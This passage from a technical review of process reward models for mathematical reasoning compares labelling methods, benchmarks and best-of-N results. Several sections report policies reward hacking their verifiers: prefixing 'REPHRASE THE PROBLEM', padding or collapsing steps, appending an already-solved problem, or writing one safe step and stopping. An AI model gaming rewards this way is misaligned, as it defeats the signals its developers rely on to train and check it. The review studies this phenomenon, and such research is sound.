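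All four PRMs trained on rollout labels did best with the last step's score, and two of them narrowly beat the vote. The product rule was therefore partly responsible for the poor result in the first trial. But a verifier that selects by the last score alone works as an ORM.

Not all rollout-trained PRMs showed this advantage. The released Math-Shepherd PRM scored 64.1% with the last step and 64.5% with the minimum. Two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, which roughly followed Math-Shepherd's method, also did better with the product.

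### Keeping the labels that two methods agree on

The team introduced consensus filtering to clean up the rollout labels. They kept a solution in the training data only if the rollouts and the 72B judge placed the first error at the same step. For example, if the rollouts placed it at step 5 and the judge placed it at step 3, they discarded the solution.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, leaving 350,000. A PRM trained on these had an F1 of 46.3, well above the 40.1 for unfiltered rollout labels but about the same as the 46.5 for judge labels alone. In this test, adding rollouts to the judge meant the PRM needed less training data, but it didn't make the PRM more accurate. It also didn't reduce the labelling work, because the team had to run both methods on all 860,000 solutions.

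The team then filtered a set of 3 million examples, which left 1.5 million:

| Labels | F1 before filtering | F1 after filtering | Best-of-8 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 | 65.4% |
| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 | 67.2% |

Hard labels gained 26 points from filtering and soft labels only nine. One reason is that filtering checks where the first error is but leaves the soft labels unchanged. If the completer succeeds in only two of eight attempts from a correct step, the judge and the hard label both mark the step as correct, but the soft label is still 0.25. Zhang and colleagues argue that such labels make it harder for the PRM to tell right steps from wrong ones.

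The PRM trained on the filtered hard labels scored higher than the one trained on PRM800K's human labels (66.5 against 56.5), though its dataset was far larger. The rollouts' contribution is less clear, because the larger experiment compares filtered and unfiltered rollout labels but has no PRM trained on the judge's labels alone. On the smaller set, the judge's labels alone had done just as well.

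### What the final verifiers gained

The team trained its final PRMs on filtered hard labels, starting from the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. The 7B PRM had an F1 score of 73.5 on ProcessBench and the 72B PRM had 78.3, by far the best among the open PRMs in the comparison. Both located the first error in more than half of the solutions that contained errors but reached the right answer.

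The 7B PRM's score is a strong result for step labels. Its starting model scored only 19.9 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to find errors, and the 72B judge that filtered its training labels scored 61.2. But the method requires a judge ten times the size of the PRM, an answer key and eight completions per step. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had no special training for this test, scored 87.9 when prompted by reasoning at length about each solution, whereas a PRM scores the steps directly.

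The gains in selecting answers were much smaller. The table compares the two PRMs with majority voting and with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an earlier ORM from Alibaba.

| Test | Majority voting | 7B PRM | 72B PRM | 72B ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B generator, 8 samples, seven benchmarks | 66.2% | 67.6% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| 72B generator, 8 samples, seven benchmarks | 70.2% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| 7B generator, 64 samples, six benchmarks | 56.3% | 56.1% | 59.2% | 60.5% |

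With the 7B generator and eight samples, the 7B PRM beat the vote on every benchmark, but only by 1.4 points on average. This was 16% of the 8.5 points that a perfect verifier would have gained. With the larger generator or more samples, the 7B PRM was slightly worse than the vote. The results with 64 samples varied a lot between benchmarks. Both PRMs beat the vote by 3.6 points on MATH500, but on the 2023 AMC, another American competition, the 7B PRM scored 67.5%, compared with 77.5% for the vote.

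The 72B PRM and the ORM both beat the majority vote in all three tests. The PRM beat the ORM by 0.4 points in the first test and trailed it in the other two. The two verifiers were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, but it offers little evidence that step labels improved answer selection. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find errors, the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. The ORM was applied to this task by having it score each solution cut off after every step. Best-of-N therefore barely distinguishes a verifier that can find errors from one that mostly can't.

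A prompted judge could also match the smaller PRM at selecting answers. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, compared the eight solutions in pairs until one was left. It averaged 67.6% with the 7B generator, the same as the 7B PRM.

Using the PRMs to guide the generator during a solution brought little further gain. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the team generated eight candidates for each step and continued from the one with the highest PRM score. This averaged 66.6% with the 72B PRM, compared with 66.5% when the ORM chose among eight complete solutions and 62.5% for majority voting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a value model may suit such a search better. The search has to pick the partial solution most likely to succeed, and a correct step can still lead into a difficult approach.

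Other results show that finding errors and guiding a search are different skills. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) compares PRMs' scores on ProcessBench's MATH problems with how well they guide three kinds of search on MATH500. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 77.1 on ProcessBench's MATH problems and Skywork-PRM-7B scored 47.2. With a Mistral generator, however, accuracy was 1.6 to 4.2 points higher with Skywork's PRM in all three searches. With a Qwen generator, the Qwen PRM did better in two of the three.

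### Harder problems and newer models

The open PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024 did especially badly on difficult mathematics. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench but 21.0 on Omni-MATH, the hardest part, and the Math-Shepherd PRM fell from 47.9 to 23.8. The PRM trained on human labels fell less, from 68.2 to 44.3, and o1-mini only from 93.2 to 82.4. Part of Skywork's drop may come from the test itself, because its PRM gives numerical scores and Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off between right and wrong steps that worked best on the grade-school problems.

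Later evaluations include stronger judges. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained a model called FARE-20B to write critiques and judgements. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, mainly studied errors in science and logic, but they also ran recent models on ProcessBench. These are the leading scores from both, next to the earlier ones:

| Model | How it judges | Average F1 | Source |
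|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted | 87.9 | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 84.6 | Xu and colleagues |
| FARE-20B | Trained to write judgements | 84.4 | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | Prompted, extended thinking | 84.4 | Sun and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted | 83.5 | Xu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted, extended thinking | 81.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted, extended thinking | 80.1 | Sun and colleagues |
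| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 | Sun and colleagues |
| ActPRM-7B | PRM | 76.0 | Xu and colleagues |

The Qwen PRM from January 2025 is still ahead of the newer PRMs here. According to the survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), ActPRM's best version started from the 7B Qwen PRM. Prompted models have a clear lead. Oddly, o1-mini, from 2024, still has the highest score, although later models are much better at mathematics. Neither of the newer comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

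Differences in prompts and settings may explain part of this, since extended thinking raised GPT-5.5 from 72.7 to 80.1. Disputed labels may also limit the scores. For flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts all agreed on the first error only 47.8% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some final labels may be wrong. A stronger judge could lose points by objecting to a gap the annotators accepted. Small differences near the top of the table probably don't mean much.

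The Qwen PRMs did much worse on other tests. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* lists a step-level F1 of 35.5 for the 72B PRM and 42.4 for the 7B version on Hard2Verify, a more difficult benchmark. On the science and logic problems in *LSR-Ben*, the 72B PRM averaged 37.4, while Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 63.8 without extended thinking. The four best PRMs on that test missed the first error in 53% of flawed solutions on average, compared with 27% for the four best prompted models. The prompted models objected to a correct step before the first error more often, in 29% of cases compared with 23% for the PRMs.

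FARE provides further evidence that the base model matters. Xu and colleagues trained two models on the same 2.5 million examples, whose step-level judgements were all about mathematics. Training raised gpt-oss-20B's score on ProcessBench from 73.9 to 84.4, and that of a version of Qwen3-8B from 38.3 to 63.5. The smaller model improved more but still finished 10 points below the larger one's starting score.

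## How strong should the completing model be?

Zhang and colleagues dealt with unreliable rollout labels by adding a 72-billion-parameter judge and discarding solutions on which the two methods disagreed. Other teams have tried to improve the rollout labels themselves, partly by studying which model should write the completions. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it also repairs more wrong steps, and a repaired step gets the same label as a correct one.

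### One formula for both errors

Let *v* be the completer's chance of reaching the known answer from a given step. With *N* completions, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

1 − (1 − *v*)^*N*

The formula is the same for correct and wrong steps. The table shows how often each kind of step gets the wrong label.

| Step | *v* | *N* = 4 | *N* = 8 | *N* = 16 | *N* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
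| Correct, very hard problem | 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| Correct, hard problem | 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Wrong, sometimes repaired | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| Wrong, often repaired | 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% | 100% |

More rollouts reduce labeling errors on correct steps but increase them on wrong steps. A stronger completer has the same effect because it raises *v* in every row.

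With eight rollouts, a label of 1 becomes more likely than 0 once the success rate *v* passes about 8%, and with 16 rollouts, once it passes about 4%. A hard label is therefore roughly a test of whether the success rate exceeds a low threshold. If a correct step has a success rate of 5% and a wrong one has 10%, the wrong step is more likely to get a label of 1 at any number of rollouts. Soft labels have the same problem, since they average 0.05 for the correct step and 0.10 for the wrong one.

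Weak and strong completers tend to make opposite errors, which helps explain why labels in *Athena* were more accurate when a weak and a strong completer agreed on them. Labels from the best such pair were 95.2% accurate, compared with 83.4% for a strong completer alone. Pairing two weak completers or two strong ones raised accuracy by almost two points. Adding more completers did not improve accuracy significantly. Part of the gain probably comes from discarding the steps that are hardest to label.

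### Errors placed too early and too late

*SCAN* used the solutions in ProcessBench to examine where these errors occur. The team tested four completers: Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each wrote eight completions per step, and the first step with no successful completion counted as the first error. Each model also attempted every question 16 times from the beginning. The team calls the share of right answers the model's self-confidence (SC), although it measures accuracy rather than how sure the model is.

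The labels were wrong for 56.2% of the solutions when Llama-3.1-8B completed them and 51.8% when the 7B Qwen model did. Labels that placed the error too early were mostly for questions where the completer had low self-confidence and often failed even after correct steps. With the Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late were mostly for questions the model usually solved, while the Llama model's late labels were spread more evenly across questions.

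When a label placed the first error too late, it was usually only slightly off. For example, a completer might still reach the correct answer from steps 4 and 5 despite a mistake at step 4, but fail every time from step 6 because the errors have accumulated. The label would then place the first error at step 6 instead of step 4.

The SCAN team concludes that the completer's strength should match the problem's difficulty. The same idea led Luo and colleagues to discard questions that their model always or never solved.

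### Adjusting labels for the completer's ability

SCAN applies this conclusion by dropping questions with low self-confidence. On the remaining questions, it accepts solutions with the right answer as fully correct and uses rollouts only on solutions with a wrong answer. It then adjusts a soft label, *c*, for how well the completer does on the whole question:

adjusted label = min(*c* / SC, 1)

Suppose a weak completer solves a question in 40% of its attempts and succeeds 30% of the time when it continues from a certain step. A stronger one solves the question 80% of the time and succeeds 60% of the time from the same step. Their soft labels for the step are 0.3 and 0.6, but both adjusted labels are 0.75, because each model's success rate from the step is three quarters of its original rate.

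SCAN uses the adjusted label only for the two steps before the apparent first error, where the real first error is most likely to be if the apparent one is too late. Earlier steps get a label of 1. For example, if SC is 0.75 and six of eight completions succeed from step 4, two from step 5 and none from step 6, the labels for those steps are 1, 0.33 and 0. The adjustment can't raise the label of a correct step from which every completion fails, since zero divided by SC is still zero, so the method also has to drop the hardest questions.

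The team first used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as both generator and completer, and produced 101,000 training examples from 7,500 MATH questions. A PRM trained on these examples, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had an F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, close to the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Adding 97,000 examples labelled by the 7B Qwen model and Llama-3.2-3B raised the F1 to 59.1.

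The SCAN paper's abstract describes an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the starting model's score when prompted to act as a judge. A better measure of the cleaning comes from a test that combined rollout labels with judgements from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. With 100,000 examples each, the PRM scored 52.5 with ordinary rollout labels and 60.8 with SCAN's.

The PRMs trained on the 1.5B completer's labels and on human labels also made different kinds of mistakes. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the 1.5B model's labels found the first error in 44.9% of flawed solutions, compared with 35.7% for the PRM trained on human labels. But it accepted only 45.4% of correct solutions, compared with 87.3%. This is what one would expect if many false negative labels had survived the cleaning.

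Accepting every solution with a right answer also mislabels some wrong steps as correct in the training data. The team could have checked these solutions with rollouts, but thought this would take too much compute, and completions from a wrong step might still have reached the right answer.

The next table gives the best-of-8 results, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as generator | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as generator |
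|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.7% | 47.1% |
| Majority voting | 68.7% | 53.2% |
| PRM, labels from the 1.5B completer | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| PRM, labels from three completers | 70.1% | 57.2% |
| PRM, human labels | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| pass@8 | 75.7% | 65.0% |

The best SCAN PRM beat majority voting by 1.4 points with the Qwen generator and by 4.0 points with the Llama generator. Much of the larger gain may be due to the PRM's starting weights, which came from the Qwen generator. Qwen's single answers were nearly 20 points more accurate than Llama's.

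### A larger completer is not always better

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels from PRM800K, with and without a method for cleaning the hard labels. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over individual steps, not the ProcessBench measure.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy after cleaning | F1 after cleaning |
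|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 69.8 | 66.9% | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 65.0 | 69.1% | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% | 67.4 | 67.2% | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 67.1 | 69.3% | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 52.1 | 68.2% | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 55.1 | 67.8% | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 54.9 | 66.7% | 68.0 |

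Before cleaning, accuracy stayed between 61% and 67% for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, well below the 86% that Math-Shepherd reported on easier grade-school problems. The three general models, though mostly larger, had much lower F1 scores than the mathematical ones. The paper doesn't specify which class F1 refers to, but the figures are consistent only if it measures how well the labels identify wrong steps, so the general models' labels missed more errors.

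Mathematical ability doesn't explain this difference. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct both solve about 83% of MATH problems with a single answer, yet their F1 scores were 54.9 and 67.1. A more likely explanation is that the general models more often go back and correct an earlier step.

The cleaning method looks for such corrections by having a judge read each completion that reaches the right answer, along with the problem and the solution so far. If the completion succeeded only by correcting the step under test, it counts as a failure for that step. In Math-Shepherd's polynomial example, the one completion that repaired the sign error would no longer count as a success, so the step would correctly get a label of 0.

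The filter raised F1 by 13 to 16 points for the general completers and by 3 to 7 for the mathematical ones, which supports the explanation. But the judge is also prompted to assess directly whether the step is correct, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's knowledge of mathematics. The judge in the table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A 14B judge gave slightly more accurate labels with six of the seven completers and equally accurate labels with the seventh.

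The filter can't correct false negatives, because it only turns successes into failures. To deal with these, the team trains a PRM on the filtered labels. Where the PRM's score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and the team retrains the PRM. In the first round, the threshold is 0.3, so a label of 0 becomes 0.85 if the PRM scores the step at 0.85, while a label of 1 stays the same if the score is 0.8. The next two rounds use thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. This works only if the PRM is right more often than the label where they differ this much, because otherwise the PRM would learn its own mistakes.

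The team tested the full procedure on 128,000 solutions, with two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math as the verifier's starting weights. These are the ProcessBench F1 scores:

| Training labels | 1.5B starting weights | 7B starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 26.0 | 30.4 |
| After the filter | 32.4 | 44.3 |
| After the filter and relabelling | 39.0 | 57.4 |

Cleaning the labels nearly doubled the 7B verifier's score, a strong result for step-level supervision. It also made the choice of base model matter more, as the larger model's lead grew from 4.4 points with ordinary labels to 18.4 with cleaned ones.

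The effect on answer selection was again small when measured against voting. In best-of-8 with four Qwen generators, the final PRM scored 2.9 to 6.8 points higher than the PRM trained on ordinary labels, which always scored below the vote. Compared with the vote, the final PRM scored 0.9 points lower with the 3B generator and 0.9, 0.1 and 1.4 points higher with the 7B, 14B and 32B generators. With the 32B generator, a single answer scored 77.9%, higher than both the final PRM (76.5%) and the vote (75.1%).

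### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, question whether step feedback should measure correctness at all. They want feedback that helps a model find right answers, and a step that is redundant or even wrong can sometimes do that. They therefore score a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

*A* = *Q*(after the step) − *Q*(before the step)

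*Q* is the chance of reaching the known answer, and *A* is known in reinforcement learning as the advantage. The completions used to estimate *A* come from a separate model, called the prover. The total reward for a step is

*Q*(base) + *α* × *A*(prover)

Here "base" means the model that the team wants to improve, and *α* sets the weight of the prover's signal.

Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. The latest step lowered the first solution's chance of success from 60% to 55% and raised the second's from 30% to 50%. A search that compares only current success rates keeps the first, even though its last step was harmful. If *α* is 0.5 and the prover has the same success rates as the base model, the rewards are 0.525 for the first and 0.60 for the second, so a search that uses them keeps the second.

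Rewarding the change in the prover's success rate also prevents a form of reward hacking. When Setlur and colleagues added the success rate itself to the reward, the model learned to begin its solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This useless step earned a high reward because a capable prover could still solve the problem after it. The step's advantage, meaning the change in success rate it produces, is about zero because the prover would have succeeded just as often without it.

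A very strong prover succeeds whether it starts before or after almost any step, and a very weak one fails either way, so neither gives a useful signal. Using the base model as its own prover doesn't help either, because a standard reinforcement learning update already uses the base model's advantages, and adding them again is equivalent to rewarding only the outcome.

One way to vary a prover's strength is to give it *K* attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *Q*, the success rate with *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *Q*)^*K*. The same formula gives the probability of a positive hard label from *K* completions, so a hard label from eight completions in effect tests the step with a prover that gets eight attempts.

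In the table, single attempts at the hard problem succeed 15% of the time after the good step and 5% after the bad one. On the easier problem, the rates are 60% and 40%.

| Attempts per prover | Gap on the hard problem | Gap on the easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 29 points | 10 points |
| 8 | 39 points | 2 points |
| 32 | 19 points | 0 points |

Eight attempts distinguish best between the steps on the hard problem but barely distinguish between them on the easier one. The right strength for the completing model therefore depends on the problem, as SCAN also found.

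Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a small reinforcement learning update improves the base model. Up to a constant, the improvement is at least

*γ* × (variance of *A*(prover) + average of *A*(prover) × *A*(base))

where *γ* is the learning rate, and the variance and average are taken over the steps that the base model might write next. The variance is large when the prover separates good steps from bad ones. The other term is negative when the prover and the base model tend to disagree about which steps help. If the two steps on the hard problem are equally likely, the bracket is 0.005 for one attempt, 0.048 for eight and 0.014 for 32.

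The bound doesn't require the prover to be better than the base model, so a weaker prover can help if it separates the steps more clearly. The proof assumes exact success rates and an idealized update, so it explains why an intermediate prover should work best but doesn't predict the size of the gain.

The experiments used Gemma models fine-tuned on MATH. The table compares the models in this method with those in the two cleaning methods.

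| Role | SCAN, smaller dataset | Noise-aware learning | Setlur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of the training solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Various Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math models | The base model or the prover |
| Completer | The same model, eight completions per step | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, eight per step | The prover: Gemma 2B, 9B or 27B, 20 per step |
| Judge | None | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None |
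| Starting weights of the verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B or 7B | Gemma 9B, only pretrained |

The results broadly match the theory. When the verifier guided a search with the 2B model, a prover with four attempts did better than provers with two or 32. Among provers of different sizes, the 9B model worked best for the 2B base model, and the 27B model worked best for the 9B base model. For the 27B base model, the weaker 9B prover worked better than the 27B model itself. In reinforcement learning, the 2B prover worked best for both the 2B and 9B models, even though both soon surpassed it during training.

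Setlur and colleagues found that guided search was 8 to 10 points more accurate than using an outcome reward model (ORM) to choose among complete solutions. When they used the same scores only to rank complete solutions from the 9B model, the gain at 128 samples was about 4 points, so much of the improvement came from guiding the search. In reinforcement learning, the step rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over an ORM's reward and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The paper doesn't compare guided search with majority voting.

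In tests of how to divide a fixed number of completions, covering more solutions with fewer completions per step worked better when the total was small. When the total was larger, it was better to use more completions on each step and estimate its success rate precisely.

### Treating rollouts as uncertain counts

Even with a suitable completer, a label based on a few rollouts is uncertain, so one option is to require more successes before labelling a step correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* tested this on mathematics and other problems with images, using 16 completions per step. With InternVL2.5-8B as the verifier's starting weights, F1 on a human-labelled test of individual steps was 65.1 when one success was enough, 64.3 when two were required and 63.0 when three were required. Soft labels scored 61.5. Starting from a Qwen model gave the same order.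 Zhang and colleagues also found that stricter rules made their PRM worse.

The team therefore kept the lenient labels and selected better solutions to train on. It scored each solution by

[*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.05] × *R*

where *p* is the share of steps labelled correct and *R* is their average success rate. A solution scores well if it contains both right and wrong steps and the positive labels rest on many successes. The best tenth of the data gave an F1 of 65.5, slightly above the 65.1 for the full dataset, while a random tenth gave 62.9. Selecting by *R* alone didn't work. At a quarter of the data, it scored 62.8, compared with 63.4 for a random quarter. The solutions with the surest labels are probably ones where the completer almost always succeeds, so they contain few errors to learn from.

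*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead trains the PRM to predict how uncertain each step's success rate is. The PRM outputs a success rate, *μ*, and a concentration, *κ*, which is higher when the prediction is more certain. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

*σ* = √(*μ*(1 − *μ*) / (*κ* + 1))

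Two steps can both have a predicted success rate of 0.75. If *κ* is 3 for one and 47 for the other, their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.06, so the second prediction is much more precise.

Training uses the observed count, such as 12 successes in 16 completions, rather than an exact target of 0.75. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the PRM assigned to that count. Suppose the PRM predicts a rate of 0.5. If *κ* is 2, all 17 possible counts are equally likely, and the loss is 2.8 whatever the count. If *κ* is extremely high, the loss is 1.6 when eight completions succeed but 6.3 when two do. Greater certainty, meaning a higher *κ*, therefore lowers the loss only when the predicted rate is close to the observed one. An additional penalty discourages a high *κ* when the two rates differ.

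The team tested this on mathematics problems with images, choosing among 16 solutions and penalizing those with many uncertain steps. Accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary PRM trained on soft labels, depending on the starting weights. The system also used the uncertainty estimates to save computation, stopping early when one solution was clearly ahead and otherwise generating new continuations from doubtful steps in a competing solution. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The paper doesn't include majority voting.

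The new PRM found wrong steps about as well as the ordinary one, with F1 scores of 61.0 and 61.5 respectively for InternVL2.5-8B. But several of the same researchers had already reached 65.1 on the same test with that model simply by using hard labels.

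## Step labels from a model's own judgement, without an answer key

Even cleaned rollout labels need a known answer and many completions per step. Since 2025, several teams have tried to remove one or both requirements by having a model judge each step directly. Some have the model write a verdict, and others derive the label from the probabilities it assigns to certain words. Without an answer key to correct them, these labels can reflect only the mathematical ability the judging model already has, so a better verifier may simply be reproducing the judgements of a stronger model.

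### Sixteen checks and a vote

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the known answer, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the team picked one check whose verdicts matched the majority at every step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 of these checks, training one version to write only the verdicts and another to write its reasons as well.

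| How Qwen3-32B made the labels | ProcessBench F1, verdicts only | ProcessBench F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, revised after self-criticism | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the known answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step gave slightly better results than showing the judge the answer (67.5 against 66.4). The team attributes the difference to the answer drawing the judge's attention to the outcome. A judge shown the answer 12 may accept the step "There are 2 days in a day" because the solution ends in 12. When the final answer is wrong, the judge may mark a correct step as an error.

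This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. Seeing the answer raised F1 to 66.4, from 63.9 for a single check without it, so on balance the answer helped. The labels that did better used 16 checks, while the judge with the answer apparently made only one, and nobody tested 16 checks with the answer. The 1.1-point lead is also small, though it appears in all four parts of ProcessBench.

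Voting corrects a judge's occasional lapses, but it can't make up for missing knowledge and makes regular mistakes more consistent. If a judge detects an error in 70% of independent checks, at least nine of 16 checks will detect it 93% of the time. If it detects the error in only 40%, nine or more will do so just 14% of the time. Lapses seem to have been common here, since voted labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for single checks.

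A further test separates the effect of voting from that of the larger judge. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also did the judging, the PRM reached 61.8 with single checks and 65.1 with voting. Without any training, the same model scores 52.2 when prompted to find errors. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a stronger judge, and using Qwen3-32B as the judge added only 2.4 points. The scores are surprisingly high, since Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on a 72B judge's labels reached only 46.5. The difference is hard to explain because the two projects used different problems, starting models and output formats.

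Rahman and colleagues also used their PRMs as the reward in reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by a 72B model, after which it averaged 34.5% on six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 43.9% when the reward came from checking final answers against the key, 44.1% with the verdict-only PRM, and 47.4% with the PRM that writes reasons. But the reward from each PRM was its final verdict on the whole solution. On three of the benchmarks, a verifier trained to give only that final verdict led to 33.5%. Adding step labels, as in the verdict-only PRM, raised this to 34.0%, and adding written reasons raised it to 41.1%.

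Using the step verdicts directly helped in one design, which gave credit or blame only to steps whose verdict matched the verdict on the solution. Accuracy on the three benchmarks rose to 44.0%. Other designs led to reward hacking. When 40% of the reward was the share of correct steps, the model split easy arithmetic into many small steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. When the reward was divided by the number of steps, the model learned to put everything into a single step. Without strict format rules, it appended a different problem that it had already solved, and the PRM graded that one instead.

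When the team directly rewarded the model for agreeing with the most common of 16 answers, training collapsed after 150 updates because the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Labels from the probability of a plus or minus sign

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without written verdicts. They prompt a model to mark each step with "+" or "−" and record the probability of each sign. To test whether step *j* is the first wrong one, they mark every earlier step "+" and step *j* "−", and add the logarithms of the probabilities:

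S(*j*) = log *p*⁺(1) + … + log *p*⁺(*j* − 1) + log *p*⁻(*j*)

If the solution has no error, the score is the sum of log *p*⁺ over all steps. Suppose a model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 after the three steps of a solution.

| First wrong step | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.25 |

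The best guess is step 2. The team doesn't use such guesses as labels directly, because models judge more reliably when they see several cases together. They put about 13 solutions into one prompt, each with its candidate marks, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM guesses the first error in every solution, the scoring model rates the whole set of guesses, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated guesses more likely. Training maximizes the average of

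S(*j*₁, …, *j_N*) + (*γ*/*N*) × Σ H(*p*(· | solution *n*))

S is the average score of the *N* guesses when the model scores them together. H is the entropy of the PRM's guesses for one solution, which is high when the PRM spreads its probability over many steps. The PRM became almost certain of its guesses too early if H had too little weight, and kept guessing nearly at random if H had too much. The team also had to penalize batches in which the PRM marked nearly every solution wrong at step 1 or entirely correct. The scoring model rated these batches highly whatever the solutions contained, because a uniform pattern is easy to continue.

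Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was both the scoring model and the starting point for the PRM, which was trained on PRM800K's solutions without their human labels. On ProcessBench, the baseline was the same model scoring one solution at a time by its plus and minus signs. F1 rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on the grade-school part and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The abstract's "up to 15%" improvement is the rise in accuracy on flawed Omni-MATH solutions, from 19% to 34%.

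The baseline is weak. The unsupervised PRM averages 48.4 over the four parts of the test and the baseline averages 37.2, but the same 14B model scores 52.2 when prompted to write out a critique. The PRM therefore recovers most of what its base model could already do with a different prompt, and it takes much less compute to run because it scores the steps without writing anything.

In answer selection, the gain over majority voting reached 6.9 points, averaged over three benchmarks, when the PRM guided a tree search with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the generator and 256 samples. Using the PRM to choose among complete solutions gained about 4.1 points over majority voting. In both cases, a 14B verifier was paired with a 1B generator, so much of the gain probably comes from the verifier's greater knowledge of mathematics. With larger generators, majority voting was a strong baseline and the tree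 search reduced accuracy.

Gadetsky and colleagues also compared their PRM with nine supervised ones in best-of-8, using solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Their PRM averaged 60.1%, and one trained the same way but on the human labels averaged 60.0%. But all ten PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and best-of-8 barely reflects how well a PRM finds errors, so the result is weak evidence that their PRM is as good as the supervised ones.

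After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 43.2% accuracy on three benchmarks with a reward from the answer key and 47.3% with the unsupervised PRM. For the 7B version, the figures were 52.6% and 54.3%. The PRM trained on human labels was much easier to exploit, and training the 7B model with it collapsed within 50 updates.

A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both PRMs. With the human-label PRM, it produced empty or meaningless answers. With the unsupervised PRM, it wrote a single correct opening step and stopped. In one case, it split an absolute-value equation into two cases without solving either, and received a score of 0.99. The reward was roughly the lowest step score, so one safe step was enough for a high reward. To find the cause of the difference, the team trained another PRM by ordinary supervised learning on the unsupervised PRM's labels. This new PRM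 didn't reward empty answers either, so the labels seem to matter more than the training method.

### Comparing the right answer with wrong ones

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, keep the answer key but drop most or all of the rollouts. Instead of having a model finish the solution, they measure how much a step changes the probability the model gives to the right answer, compared with several wrong ones. With one wrong answer, the reward is

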